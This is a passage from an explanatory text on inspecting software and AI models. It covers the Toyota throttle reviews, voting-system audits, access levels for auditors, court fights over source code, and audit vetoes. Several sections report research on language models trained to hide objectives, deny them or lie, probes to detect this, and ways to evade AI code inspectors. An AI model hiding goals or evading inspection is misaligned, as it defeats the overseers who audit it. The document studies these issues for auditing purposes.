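Reviewers who trained on the same textbooks are likely to miss the same things, which raises the chance that all of them miss a flaw. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding an easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding a hard one. The average is still 30%, but the chance that five reviewers all miss a random flaw is now (0.5⁵ + 0.9⁵) / 2, or about 31%. Nearly all the missed flaws are hard ones, which a saboteur would also choose to plant. In Hack-a-Vote, the pairs seem to have had little tendency to miss the same hacks. If each pair found 82% of the hacks independently, both pairs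 would find about two thirds of them and both would miss about 3%, which roughly matches the results.

The overlap between two reviewers' findings can also be used to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one reviewer finds ten flaws, another finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer found four of the first one's ten, or 40%. If the second reviewer found 40% of all the flaws, there are 20 in total. Together the reviewers found 14, so about six remain. Shared blind spots make this estimate too low, because the overlap doesn't reflect flaws that both reviewers tend to miss.

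### Two reviews of Toyota's throttle

In the late 2000s many American drivers complained that their Toyotas had sped up on their own. In these cars, software read the accelerator pedal's position and set how far to open the throttle, the valve that controls the engine's power. The pedal had no mechanical link to the throttle. The US road-safety regulator asked NASA engineers whether the electronics could be responsible.

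NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes "unrestricted access" to the system's design and source code. The engineers examined more than 280,000 lines from the 2005 Camry and found no path through the software that would open the throttle without the driver. They wrote that modern cars are so complex that no reasonable amount of analysis can prove the absence of errors, and that their failure to find proof of a fault "does not vindicate the system".

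The software study lasted about four months. NASA reports that its engineers worked in offices that Toyota controlled, on computers that Toyota supplied, and met Toyota's engineers up to four times a day. They ran three programs that search source code for errors, because in their experience the warnings from different tools overlap very little. They also built models of the parts most likely to be at fault and used a program to explore every possible execution of those models. They found some potential problems this way, but all required unrealistic delays and none would have caused the car to accelerate.

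The plaintiffs in a lawsuit over a fatal Camry crash later hired Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in software built into machines. In his slides for the 2013 trial, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr concluded that the software had bugs that could cause unintended acceleration. His team had spent about 18 months with the code and could build on NASA's work.

The software consisted of 24 tasks that were all supposed to run continuously. One of them, which the slides call Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle and ran all five fail-safe modes NASA had described. Barr found that changing a single bit in memory could stop a task. If Task X stopped, the fail-safes would stop too, and the throttle could stay open at its last setting while another task kept driving its motor. In a vehicle test in which the task stopped, a car with its cruise control set to 68 mph accelerated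 to over 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

Barr attributes part of the difference between the two reviews to information that NASA lacked or that Toyota had given it incorrectly. Some of that information concerned the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps temporary data. If the stack overflows, it can overwrite data that other tasks need.

| | NASA | Barr |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the code | about 4 months | about 18 months |
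| Most of the stack ever in use | 41%, according to Toyota | 94%, by the team's own analysis |
| Error correction in main memory | believed present | found absent |
| Backup copies of critical variables | believed universal | found missing for some, including the throttle command |
| Code of the chip that monitors the main processor | not provided | reviewed |

Most of the NASA column comes from Barr, who worked for Toyota's opponents. But NASA's report lists error correction and backup copies among the system's protections, so NASA clearly believed the system had them. Reviewers can check facts like these themselves, as the Pvote reviewers could, and NASA would have done better to rely less on Toyota's answers. But Toyota couldn't have provided the monitoring chip's code, because its supplier had never given it a copy.

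Barr's evidence has limits too. The vehicle tests showed what happens when Task X stops running, but not how often it stops on the road. Barr admitted that he couldn't identify with certainty the defect behind the crash, and argued that restarting the car erases the evidence. The jury found Toyota liable, but that doesn't mean software caused most of the complaints. NASA found that complaints increased when the subject was in the news, and that drivers caused some of the incidents by pressing the wrong pedal.

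Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, criticised NASA for largely studying a single scenario, in which the throttle opens wide, the brakes seem not to work and the car records no fault. NASA chose this scenario because more than half of the Camry complaints it reviewed described wide throttle openings of unknown cause, but the choice left much less time for anything else. The US Department of Transportation announced that the investigation had identified no electronic cause of dangerous unintended acceleration. This was accurate, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding that no such cause existed.

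The two reviews contradict each other less than they seem to. NASA reported finding no fault after searching for four months, and Barr reported finding one after a longer search with more material.

### Voting machines that had passed inspection

Sometimes an earlier inspection missed serious flaws because nobody had asked the inspectors to look for them. In 2007 California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned a "Top-to-Bottom Review" of voting systems that the state had already certified. Several of the researchers who had tested reviewers in the classroom and laboratory took part as reviewers themselves. Yee helped review the source code of Sequoia's machines, and Sherr, Stegers and Yee (2007) reported significant security weaknesses throughout the system. Dan Wallach, one of the creators of Hack-a-Vote, joined the team that examined security problems in Hart InterCivic's machines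 for *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System* (Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues, 2007).

The companies that had tested such machines for certification mostly checked whether the machines worked and whether voters, including disabled voters, could use them. They did little to search for serious security flaws. As in the experiment with the MD5 passwords, people who weren't looking for security problems found few. A certificate may describe its tests accurately and still mislead a voter who assumes they covered sabotage.

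The *Voatz Security Assessment* (2020) lists four earlier assessments of Voatz, an app for voting by phone, between July 2018 and October 2019, as well as a report by researchers at MIT. Trail of Bits' *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* (2020) describes the first white-box review, which included access to the company's server software. The review confirmed the problems that MIT had found and produced 79 findings in all, a third of them high-severity according to Government Technology. The earlier reviewers had seen less of the system, so the number alone doesn't prove that they were incompetent.

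### One reader against many

An owner who publishes its source code can get far more readers than it could hire. The programmer Eric Raymond's classic argument for doing so is that "many eyes make all bugs shallow" (quoted in Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014, *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*), because a flaw that baffles one reader will be obvious to another with different knowledge. Public readers are also more likely to be independent of one another than five consultants from the same firm, and the owner can't choose them.

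Swiss Post commissioned reviews of its online voting system, whose code came from the Spanish company Scytl, before it published the source code in early 2019. Within weeks of publication, the researchers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague announced a serious flaw in the system's cryptography.

The system shuffled the encrypted votes before counting them, so that nobody could link a vote to a voter. The server that shuffled them had to prove that it had not changed any votes. Its proof used commitments, which are published values that bind someone to a number without revealing it. These commitments were binding only if nobody knew a secret about how the system had generated its parameters, and the code failed to ensure this. Whoever ran the server could have learned the secret, replaced votes and still produced a proof that passed every check. An outsider would have had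 to take over the server first, but the proof was meant to protect voters from a dishonest server.

Swiss Post replied that someone had already identified the error in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. If so, the earlier review had partly worked, but nobody outside could tell that the repair was incomplete. Publishing the code let people with no contract check the repair as well as the original code.

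The usual reply to Raymond is that publishing code doesn't make anyone read it. Examples include the Heartbleed flaw and Sendmail, a widely used email program that still had serious security holes after its code had been public for nearly 20 years. Each potential reader may assume that somebody else is doing the tedious work, especially if the program is dull and its flaws affect few people. Even people who do read the code miss things. In Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, researchers traced 71 security problems that developers had missed when reviewing changes to the code.

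Owners can reward outsiders for reporting flaws in their software, as Swiss Post now does for its new voting system. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 31 December 2021* (2021) includes a report from the security researcher Ruben Santamarta, who found that a digital signature left out a piece of information it should have covered. In theory, a third party could have used this flaw to introduce its own voting cards and cast votes with them. Swiss Post fixed the flaw and paid a total of €27,600 in rewards for the period the update covers. The corresponding sum in Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 31 December 2022* (2022) was €6,400. The decline may mean that fewer flaws remained or that fewer people were looking, but the payments alone aren't enough to tell which.

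Even paid reviewers need code they can build and understand. The NSW Electoral Commission in Australia, which also used Scytl's software, published a code review that recommended Scytl provide better design documents and a version reviewers could build without extra work. Reviewers who can't build a program can't easily run it to test a suspicion, and they may spend much of their budget working out what the code is for.

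An owner that won't publish its code can still get some of the benefits of many readers by admitting several inspectors with different backgrounds and paying them for each flaw they find. But it will miss the readers nobody would have thought to invite, who matter most when finding a fault takes rare knowledge. A competent programmer with no training in cryptography, for example, could have read the code for the Swiss commitments many times without noticing the fault in it.

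### Programs that learn their rule

All these reviewers were reading text that people had written, but a learned model's rule is in its weights. Suppose that a second imaginary lender calculates a score for each applicant:

score = a × monthly income in thousands of euros + b × years at current address + c

The program accepts anyone with a score above zero. If training produces the weights a = 2, b = 0 and c = −3, the lender accepts people who earn more than €1,500 a month. If training on different data produces a = 0, b = 1 and c = −5, the lender ignores income and accepts people who have lived at the same address for more than five years. The source code is the same in both cases, so an inspector who saw only the code could not tell which applicants the lender refuses.

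An inspector could work out the rule from three weights in a minute, but a large AI model has billions. No programmer chose them individually or wrote comments explaining what each one does, and a single weight can affect the model's behaviour on many unrelated subjects, so reading them one by one is hopeless. Researchers have methods for finding patterns in a model's internal activity, but these don't yet let an inspector read the model's rule the way one can read the €1,500 threshold.

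The main obstacle to inspecting a language model is the number of possible inputs, not Rice's theorem. A model that does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word it produces always finishes that calculation, so in principle an inspector could learn its response to every input by trying them all. But if a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of just 100 words or fragments. An inspector can test only a tiny sample of these, and the owner may have trained the model to behave differently on an input outside the sample.

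The source code is still worth reading because it can show what the training rewarded, which records the owner discarded before training, and whether handwritten rules override the model's answer. Idaho, for example, discarded most of its data before it built its care formula, and an inspector could have found that serious fault without understanding the formula.

### AI models as inspectors

As of late 2026, AI models have made it much cheaper to search ordinary source code for flaws. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition for automated systems that use AI to find and repair flaws. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 86% of the flaws planted in widely used open-source programs, up from 37% in the semi-final a year earlier. The flaws were mostly of well-known types, so the figure may not carry over to a subtle cryptographic error or to sabotage by an expert.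 But models have become considerably more capable since then, and an inspector who reads a large program without their help is now likely to miss flaws that a model would have caught.

Because a model can read code at little cost, an inspector can have it read the same 100,000 lines fifty times, looking for a different type of flaw each time, which no human team would do. But these readings are not independent, because the model will tend to miss the same kinds of flaws each time. Using models from several developers would probably leave fewer flaws undetected. NASA used several search tools for the same reason.

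A company that wants to hide something in its code may be able to rehearse for an inspection that uses AI. It can give the code to the same publicly available model that the inspector will use, and rewrite the hidden part until the model no longer finds it. The company could hardly do this with a human expert without raising suspicion. An inspector can make rehearsal harder by keeping the choice of models and instructions secret, and by reading the most important parts of the code in person.

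False alarms are less of a problem than they used to be, because a model can often produce an input that triggers the flaw it reports. Anyone can run the program on that input to see whether the report is true, so the relying party doesn't need to trust the model or the inspector. Models can also write formal proofs that a program has a certain property, and a much simpler program can check those proofs. This could make it practical for owners to supply proofs for programs that nobody would have paid to verify by hand.

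The usefulness of a proof depends on which property someone chose to prove. Proving that the lender's program refuses everyone who earns under €1,500 doesn't show whether a lender should refuse them. Inspectors also have to judge how much a flaw matters. One of Toyota's engineers testified that all automotive software has bugs and that the issue is whether a bug is "an important material bug". A longer list of bugs from an AI model would not have settled that issue, because Barr and Toyota disagreed about how likely the bugs were to hurt anyone and how much protection a carmaker owes its customers.

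## Access: what the inspector is allowed to see

NASA had "unrestricted access" to Toyota's software but never saw the monitoring chip's code. Such gaps are common because an owner can grant some kinds of access without others. For example, it can show inspectors its source code but withhold its logs, or let them run any number of tests but not question its programmers.

### What each kind of access can establish

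Documents are usually the easiest thing for an owner to hand over. A manual for the imaginary lender's program would include the €1,500 threshold, and an internal test report might show that the lender knew the program mishandled some applications. An inspector can use documents alone to establish what the owner intended and knew, but not what the program does.

An inspector who can query a program can prove that a fault exists by triggering it. How much each query reveals depends on the form of the answer. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the inspector was an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, which couldn't see the weights of the medical models it examined but did receive their log-odds. These are scores that show how close a model came to the opposite answer. If the second imaginary lender's program returned its score, three well-chosen applications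 would be enough to work out all three weights, whereas answers of "accept" or "refuse" would only narrow them down.

Language models choose each word at random according to a list of probabilities, and an inspector who can see the list needs far fewer queries to find rare answers. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer one time in 1,000, an inspector who sees only the answers and asks the question 1,000 times has a 37% chance of missing it. An inspector who sees the list can read that answer's probability after asking once.

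*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways to make queries more informative. The owner can show the inspector the model's written reasoning, switch off the filters that block dangerous questions, or supply a version without the training that makes it refuse. Without such access, an inspector who gets no answer to a dangerous question may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is refusing to answer.

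Owners who let an inspector read source code often require the inspector to use a locked computer with no internet connection and no way to copy files. By reading the code, the inspector can find things that no reasonable number of queries would reveal, such as the lender's exception for one customer number. If the inspector can also build and run the program on that computer, they can test a suspicion immediately.

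With a learned model's weights, an inspector can calculate how a slight change to any part of the input would affect the output, and so search for failures systematically. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether a dangerous ability the owner tried to remove comes back. The model's internal activity may show what it has detected about a user even when its answer doesn't mention it.

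Training data shows what a model could have learned. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites researchers who found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used training sets. Logs show what the deployed program did to real people. If the lender refused 40 applicants who earned more than €1,500, its logs would show the refusals even if no tester could reproduce them, provided that nobody had altered the logs.

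Staff can explain why the code is as it is and where to look for trouble. They can also be wrong, as Toyota's engineers apparently were about the stack.

Charnock and colleagues also count time as part of access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators mostly have to use existing tests and can rarely repeat one that goes wrong.

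The code also asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. At AL1, the lowest, the inspector can submit queries and receives minimal information about the model. At AL2, the inspector also sees some internals, such as word probabilities, and receives substantial information. At AL3, the inspector has full access to the internals and receives comprehensive information, which might suit a model whose release depends on the result. These levels would help a relying party compare inspections, but they don't show whether an inspector could have found a particular fault.

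### Whether seeing inside helps

In 2021, while the AI Act was being drafted, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit.

One of their reasons is that an owner who knows the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Another is that even some successful black-box attacks depended on white-box access to another model. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, using models with public weights, and then found that the attacks also worked on the secret ones.

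Casper and colleagues also argue that internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. Queries can only produce examples in which the model did or didn't do this. But if nothing in the model's internal activity distinguished users who said they were conservative from users who said they were liberal, the model would have no basis for treating them differently. In practice, an inspector can only report that they looked for such a difference and found none, and Casper and colleagues admit that the methods are imperfect.

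In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested the value of access with an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged teams of researchers to discover it. Teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The team limited to queries failed, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* This is good evidence that access helps, though only one team lacked the weights and data. Because the successful teams had both, the game doesn't show which mattered more.

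Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access more systematically. They represented the inspector by a probe, a small neural network trained to do one inspection task. They varied the probe's access to the inspected model, the number of queries, and the probe's size, which stood for computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the model's raw score or word probabilities, then its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation, starting with the one nearest the output.

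In the first task, the probe estimated how much a model's average prediction differed between two groups of people. In the second, it tried to detect cheating by an owner who answered a query about one case with the model's response to another. Both tasks used more than a thousand small models with five inputs each. In the third, the probe tried to detect when four large language models with 24 to 72 billion weights were lying.

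For the last two tasks, Goyal and colleagues report the probability that the probe gives a random dishonest answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Random guessing would give 0.50, and a perfect probe would give 1.

| Task | Deeper access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between groups (average error) | cuts error by 0.01 to 0.03 | cuts error by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe is fairly large | cuts error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
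| Substituted answers (score) | raises score from 0.50 to about 0.69 | helps up to about 100 queries per model | rarely helps |
| Lies (score) | first hidden layer adds 0.13, each later one at most 0.01 | adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

Access made little difference in the first task because an inspector can measure the gap between two averages of a model's answers from the answers themselves, and mainly needs enough of them. In the second task, a prediction alone gave the probe no information about which case had produced it, so neither more queries nor a larger probe helped. Access to the layer nearest the input did help, probably because that layer still carried traces of the case the model had really received. A more careful cheat would forge the internal activity too, though Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder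 than changing an answer.

The results on lies are less encouraging than the table suggests. The probes learned from examples in which someone had instructed the model to deceive. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on new examples of the same kind but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds of lie. In one of these other kinds, a model deliberately chose a different answer from the one it would normally give, and the probes did about as well as guessing on two of the language models. More access sometimes lowered the scores, perhaps because the probes had learned peculiarities of their training examples. An inspector looking for an unknown form of deception would have no labelled examples of it.

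Goyal and colleagues conclude that owners can sometimes bargain with inspectors by offering more queries in place of deeper access. Charnock and colleagues doubt that different kinds of access can replace one another, noting that a hidden trigger is very hard to find with queries even if the inspector has all the training data. The experiment supports both positions, depending on the task. Extra queries worked well for measuring an average, but lie detection scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer.

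The strongest evidence for queries comes from *AuditBench*, in which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and was trained not to admit it. An AI investigator then examined each version with different tools and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, a black-box one that did not use the models' internals, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that used the internals did worse than the best tool, and one that altered the internal activity to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3%.

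The investigator's black-box tools allowed more than ordinary chat with the model. In the most successful one, a second model generated many varied prompts, and the inspected model continued them as plain text, outside the chat format in which it had learned to keep its secret. Another let the investigator write the first words of the model's answer. An owner who offers "black-box access" through an ordinary chat page may be withholding both of these methods.

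Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often failed to benefit from tools that produced good evidence, because it underused them, couldn't tell useful results from noise, or didn't turn those results into a hypothesis. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might make better use of internals. Their result therefore shows that white-box access can add little for an inspector who doesn't know how to use it, but it doesn't rule out that the internals contained something useful.

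Seeing the internals can also help an inspector decide which queries to try. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method for changing a model's internal activity and measuring the effect on its predictions. The method often indicated substantial bias where ordinary black-box tests had found little. A different black-box test then confirmed that the bias was real. An inspector without access to the internals could have run that test, but would have had less reason to think of it.

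### Why owners refuse, and what they offer instead

An owner's most obvious fear is that an inspector will take its secrets. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Even partial access can leak information. According to Charnock and colleagues, someone who sees word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Goyal and colleagues say that outsiders can extract training data from a model, or train an imitation of it, just by querying it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends black-box access as the minimum for an audit, partly because it reduces the risks of deeper access, though it doesn't remove them.

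An inspector who works for several AI companies could unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. Casper and colleagues reply that companies already run a bigger risk by regularly hiring one another's staff. That is a good answer for honest inspectors, but a dishonest one could misuse a model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, for example to help with a cyberattack.

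Government inspection adds the risk that the state will keep quiet about a security flaw it finds and use it for spying. Secrecy agreements do little to restrain a state, and a company that opens its code to one government may find it hard to refuse others.

Owners and inspectors can reduce these risks without giving up access. One option is for inspectors to work in a secure room at the owner's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this to the inspection of nuclear sites, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes another option, "clean teams" of people who may see confidential information but are kept out of their own organisation's competitive decisions.

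Another option is to let inspectors run their own code on the owner's servers, so that they can study the weights but never copy them. Or the owner can give inspectors a mock model for developing tests, then run those tests on the real model. Inspectors then have to trust that the owner ran the tests, unless the owner can prove it cryptographically. Deciding which results are safe to release is also hard. Casper and colleagues note that a small sample of the weights may be harmless, while certain products of weights and internal activity could allow someone to reconstruct the model. They suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

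The legal safeguards are confidentiality agreements and, in litigation, protective orders. A protective order is a court order that limits who may see the material and what they may do with it, and a judge can punish someone who violates it.

Restrictions differ in how much they protect the owner and how much they hinder the inspector. A ban on storage devices makes copying harder and barely hinders the inspector. A ban on running the program prevents the inspector from testing anything, yet it protects very little, because a program can run on a locked computer without leaving it. Two disputes in New Jersey were largely about such details.

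### Breath tests in New Jersey

Twenty people facing drunk-driving charges in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine made by Draeger. The Supreme Court of New Jersey recounts in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) that Draeger at first refused to disclose the source code under any circumstances. A retired judge held four months of hearings without the code and found the machine generally reliable. Evan Levow, a defence lawyer, answered the claim that the code was proprietary by saying that "constitutional rights are not proprietary", according to Insurance Journal's *N.J. Weighs Reliability of Drunk Driver Testing Machine* (2007).

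In *State v. Chun*, the court found considerable merit in the argument that the code was unnecessary, since how a machine works may hardly matter if it consistently measures samples of known alcohol content correctly. But Draeger then asked to join the case, and the court gave the defendants a chance to have the code examined because constitutional rights were at stake. The court wanted one independent software company to do this, and its 2007 order gave the company 90 days from receiving the code to report.

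The parties couldn't agree on a company. The retired judge was then supposed to choose one, but he told the court that he wasn't well equipped to do so. So the court let Draeger and the defendants each hire their own. The two reports reached different conclusions, and it took ten more days of testimony to resolve the differences.

The review uncovered an error. The Alcotest measures each breath in two ways, with infrared light and with a fuel cell that reacts to alcohol. If the results of two breaths differed too much, it required a third, which made six readings. The programmer had reserved space for only four, so the program overwrote the second fuel-cell reading. If that was the lowest valid reading, the machine reported the next lowest, and a driver slightly under the legal limit could in principle appear to be over it. Draeger's own expert found the error. The individual readings on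 the printout were still correct, so the court ordered prosecutors to recalculate every result from three breaths.

Access to a member of Draeger's staff revealed a feature of the code that both software companies' experts had missed when they read the source code. As fuel cells age, they react more slowly, and the machine measures too little alcohol. To compensate, the program could raise the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the difference between it and the infrared reading. The defendants learned of this adjustment only near the end of testimony by Brian Shaffer, the Draeger programmer responsible for the code. They objected that Draeger had advertised the two measurements as independent. The court agreed that the adjustment undercut the advertising but found that it didn't make the machine unreliable.

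The court accepted the Alcotest on several conditions. The state had to have the overflow corrected, recalibrate each machine every six months instead of every year, and have the software print its version number on every report. According to the official summary of the decision, the review found "few actual errors", but a later New Jersey court called the errors significant. Both descriptions are defensible, because the review found little wrong in the code overall, but the overflow could have affected whether someone was convicted.

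### TrueAllele and the million-dollar condition

After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, police recovered a revolver and a ski mask with traces of DNA. Some of the samples were unsuitable for traditional analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software analyses difficult mixtures. TrueAllele calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA data would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person had. The results linked Corey Pickett to the revolver and the mask.

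*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a decision of the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, describes the terms Cybergenetics offered when Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code. The defence expert could read the code on an isolated computer at a time and place the company chose, monitored by an employee and a video camera. The expert could take only handwritten notes and would have to give them to the company afterwards. A breach would bring an automatic fine of $1,000,000.

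Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years (17,000 working hours) to read the 170,000 lines. Perlin was arguing that the defence didn't need the code, but the court took his estimate as evidence that the offer was inadequate. An AI model could read that much code far faster today, but under these conditions the company would have to allow it on the isolated computer.

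Nathaniel Adams, the defence expert, objected that he couldn't build or run the program, or email colleagues who knew more about biology or statistics. He also doubted that any expert would accept the financial liability. Cybergenetics and the prosecutors later softened some terms, allowing the expert to work at the prosecutor's office and keep the notes. But notes still had to be handwritten, and the $1,000,000 penalty still applied, even to a negligent breach. They also wanted the defence to carry $3,000,000 of insurance.

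The trial judge refused Pickett's request, but the Appellate Division reversed that decision in February 2021. It ruled that if the state relies on new DNA software of this kind, a defendant who shows a particular need for the source code and development records may have them under a protective order. It left the terms to the trial judge but pointed to a model order from a federal court in California that handles major patent cases. That order lets reviewers print portions of code and imposes no automatic fine. If those terms protect code well enough between competitors in a patent dispute, it is hard to see why a murder defendant's expert should need stricter ones.

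Eighteen other courts had refused to order the release of TrueAllele's code. The Appellate Division thought those courts had relied too heavily on one another, on Perlin's testimony and on studies in which he had taken part. Of the seven studies of TrueAllele in peer-reviewed journals, he was an author of six and had advised on the seventh. None of the studies examined whether the code implemented the method correctly.

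The court also distinguished the software from a breath test, because a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. This slightly overstates the difference. If the program's ratios are correct, at most one in 1,000 people who didn't contribute to a sample should receive a ratio of 1,000 or more. Testers can check this by comparing known mixtures with thousands of people known not to have contributed to them. But TrueAllele's users may report much larger ratios, and testing a ratio of a billion this way would take billions of comparisons.

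Two other DNA programs influenced the decision. New York City's medical examiner had used one called FST in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered the release of its code, reviewers found that it left some of the data out of its calculations without notifying the user. Validation studies had not revealed this, and the city stopped using the program. The court also cited errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. These are a much weaker argument for reading source code, because the court conceded that testing had detected them before code review did. STRmix (2021) also responded that some of the claims about its program in the case's briefs were incorrect.

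Most American defendants seem to have had less success than Pickett. Khan writes that courts have given inconsistent reasons for refusing them access. Some said the prosecution couldn't be made to produce code it didn't own, and others said the defendant hadn't shown a need for it. A defendant may be unable to show that need without first reading the code, because the best proof would often be an error that only a reader could find. Pickett was able to show it partly because others had already found errors in similar programs.

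### Rights to see source code, and limits on demanding it

Article 74 of the EU's AI Act lets a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products are legal, demand the source code of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one used in hiring or credit scoring. The authority must give reasons, and it must need the code to check whether the system meets the act's requirements. It must also have first tried tests and checks based on the owner's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

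The same article gives authorities access to the data that the owner used to train and test the system. For a learned model, this data may be more useful than the source code. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone most of them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

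People affected by a decision have a weaker right of access. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling (C-203/22) entitles them to an explanation rather than the algorithm. But the court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to their information when access would reveal a trade secret.

Some trade agreements limit when governments may demand source code. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids each country to require access to source code owned by a person or company from another member country as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. The Trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP) has a similar ban for mass-market software. Software companies wanted these clauses partly because they feared that governments would pass their code to local competitors.

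Under an exception in the North American agreement, a regulator or court may still require a company to hand over source code for a specific investigation, inspection, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against disclosure. An order like the one in Pickett would be allowed, but a law that made every foreign software company submit its code before selling anything probably wouldn't. That limit makes it harder to inspect programs before they do harm. In 2023 the United States stopped supporting a ban on source code requirements in trade talks at the World Trade Organization, saying that it wanted room to regulate technology companies.

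India, which belongs to neither agreement, provided an example of the dispute. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the Indian government was proposing to make smartphone manufacturers share their source code for security testing, and that companies including Apple and Samsung objected. The government denied proposing to force companies to hand over their code and said it was still consulting the industry on security rules.

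## Reporting: what the inspector may tell the public

An inspector with full access to a program may still be unable to tell the public why it is safe or unsafe. This mattered little in the New Jersey breath-test case, because both sides' experts explained their findings to a court that could question them. Most people who want to know about an AI model's risks can't question the inspector. They have only the published report, and the inspector's agreement with the owner usually limits what it can say.

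### Four ways to keep a finding quiet

Suppose the imaginary lender lets an inspector read its source code, and the inspector finds the line that accepts any application with one particular customer number. If the lender has a veto over conclusions, it can forbid the inspector to say that the program breaks its own rule. If it has only a redaction right, which lets it remove information from the published report, the inspector can state that conclusion but may have to leave out the line of code that proves it.

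The lender could also have limited the questions beforehand, for example by asking only whether the program applies the €1,500 threshold correctly to applicants with ordinary customer numbers. The inspector would truthfully have answered yes. Or the lender could have let the inspector publish everything and then quoted only the most flattering sentence in its advertisements.

Vetoes are the most drastic of these powers, and AI companies have had them in recent inspections. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before it could publish its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the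 evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Anthropic could similarly veto, or redact any part of, another METR publication, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

A veto does most harm when nobody knows how many inspections took place. Suppose again that an inspector approves 95% of sound programs and 30% of faulty ones, and that the relying party starts out 70% sure that a program is sound. One favourable report raises that to 88%, even if the owner could have vetoed it. But suppose the owner hires five such inspectors, whose verdicts are independent, and vetoes every unfavourable report. The chance that a faulty program gets at least one approval is

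1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83,

and a sound program almost always gets one. A relying party who knows only that at least one inspector approved should therefore be about 74% sure, barely more than at the start.

A relying party that knows an inspection took place can also learn from the absence of a report. Suppose the owner announces one inspection and no report appears. If the only possible reason is that the inspector didn't approve the program, the relying party's confidence should fall from 70% to about 14%. An owner with a veto therefore has good reason not to disclose an inspection until it knows the result.

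### HireVue's publicity for its audit

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants, including from recorded video interviews. In 2020 it hired ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit its algorithms. When HireVue publicised the audit in January 2021, it quoted the finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, read the audit and objected in *Fast Company* that it didn't support such a general claim. ORCAA had studied one narrow use, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. It had not examined the facial analysis or the predictions of employees' performance that critics had attacked HireVue for.

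HireVue announced at the same time that it had dropped facial analysis from new assessments, which gave ORCAA less reason to study it. But an applicant who had taken an older assessment could easily have read the announcement as clearing the software that scored them. HireVue could give that impression without altering the audit, so the best protection is for the inspector to keep the right to publish the whole report and publicly correct the owner's account of it.

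### Six days at OpenAI

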